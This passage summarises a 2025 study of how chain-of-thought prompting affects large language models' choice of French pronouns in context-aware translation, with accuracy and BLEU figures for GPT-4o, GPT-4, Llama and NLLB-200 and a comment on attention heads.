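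Larger language models choose pronouns much more accurately, at least on short examples. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 12 of them on Bawden and colleagues' French sentence pairs. GPT-4o chose the right translation for 97% of the 100 test examples when instructed to reason step by step, and for 90% when it answered directly. The 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, without Mąka and colleagues' extra training on context, got 64%. The two models' scores aren't exactly comparable, because NLLB-200 wrote its own translation and a program matched it to the more similar option. The sentences had also been online for years, so some of them may have been in the language models' training data.

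Reasoning didn't help every model. GPT-4's score dropped from 94% to 88%, and the smallest Llama model couldn't follow the instructions at all. When the models had to write the translations themselves, reasoning raised GPT-4o's BLEU score from 49 to 54 but lowered the scores of several weaker models.

One step in the reasoning prompt is to find the text in the first English sentence that the pronoun refers to. A model that follows this step writes down the antecedent before choosing a French pronoun. Attention heads could then get the antecedent from the written reasoning, so the heads that matter may differ from those that matter when the same model translates directly.
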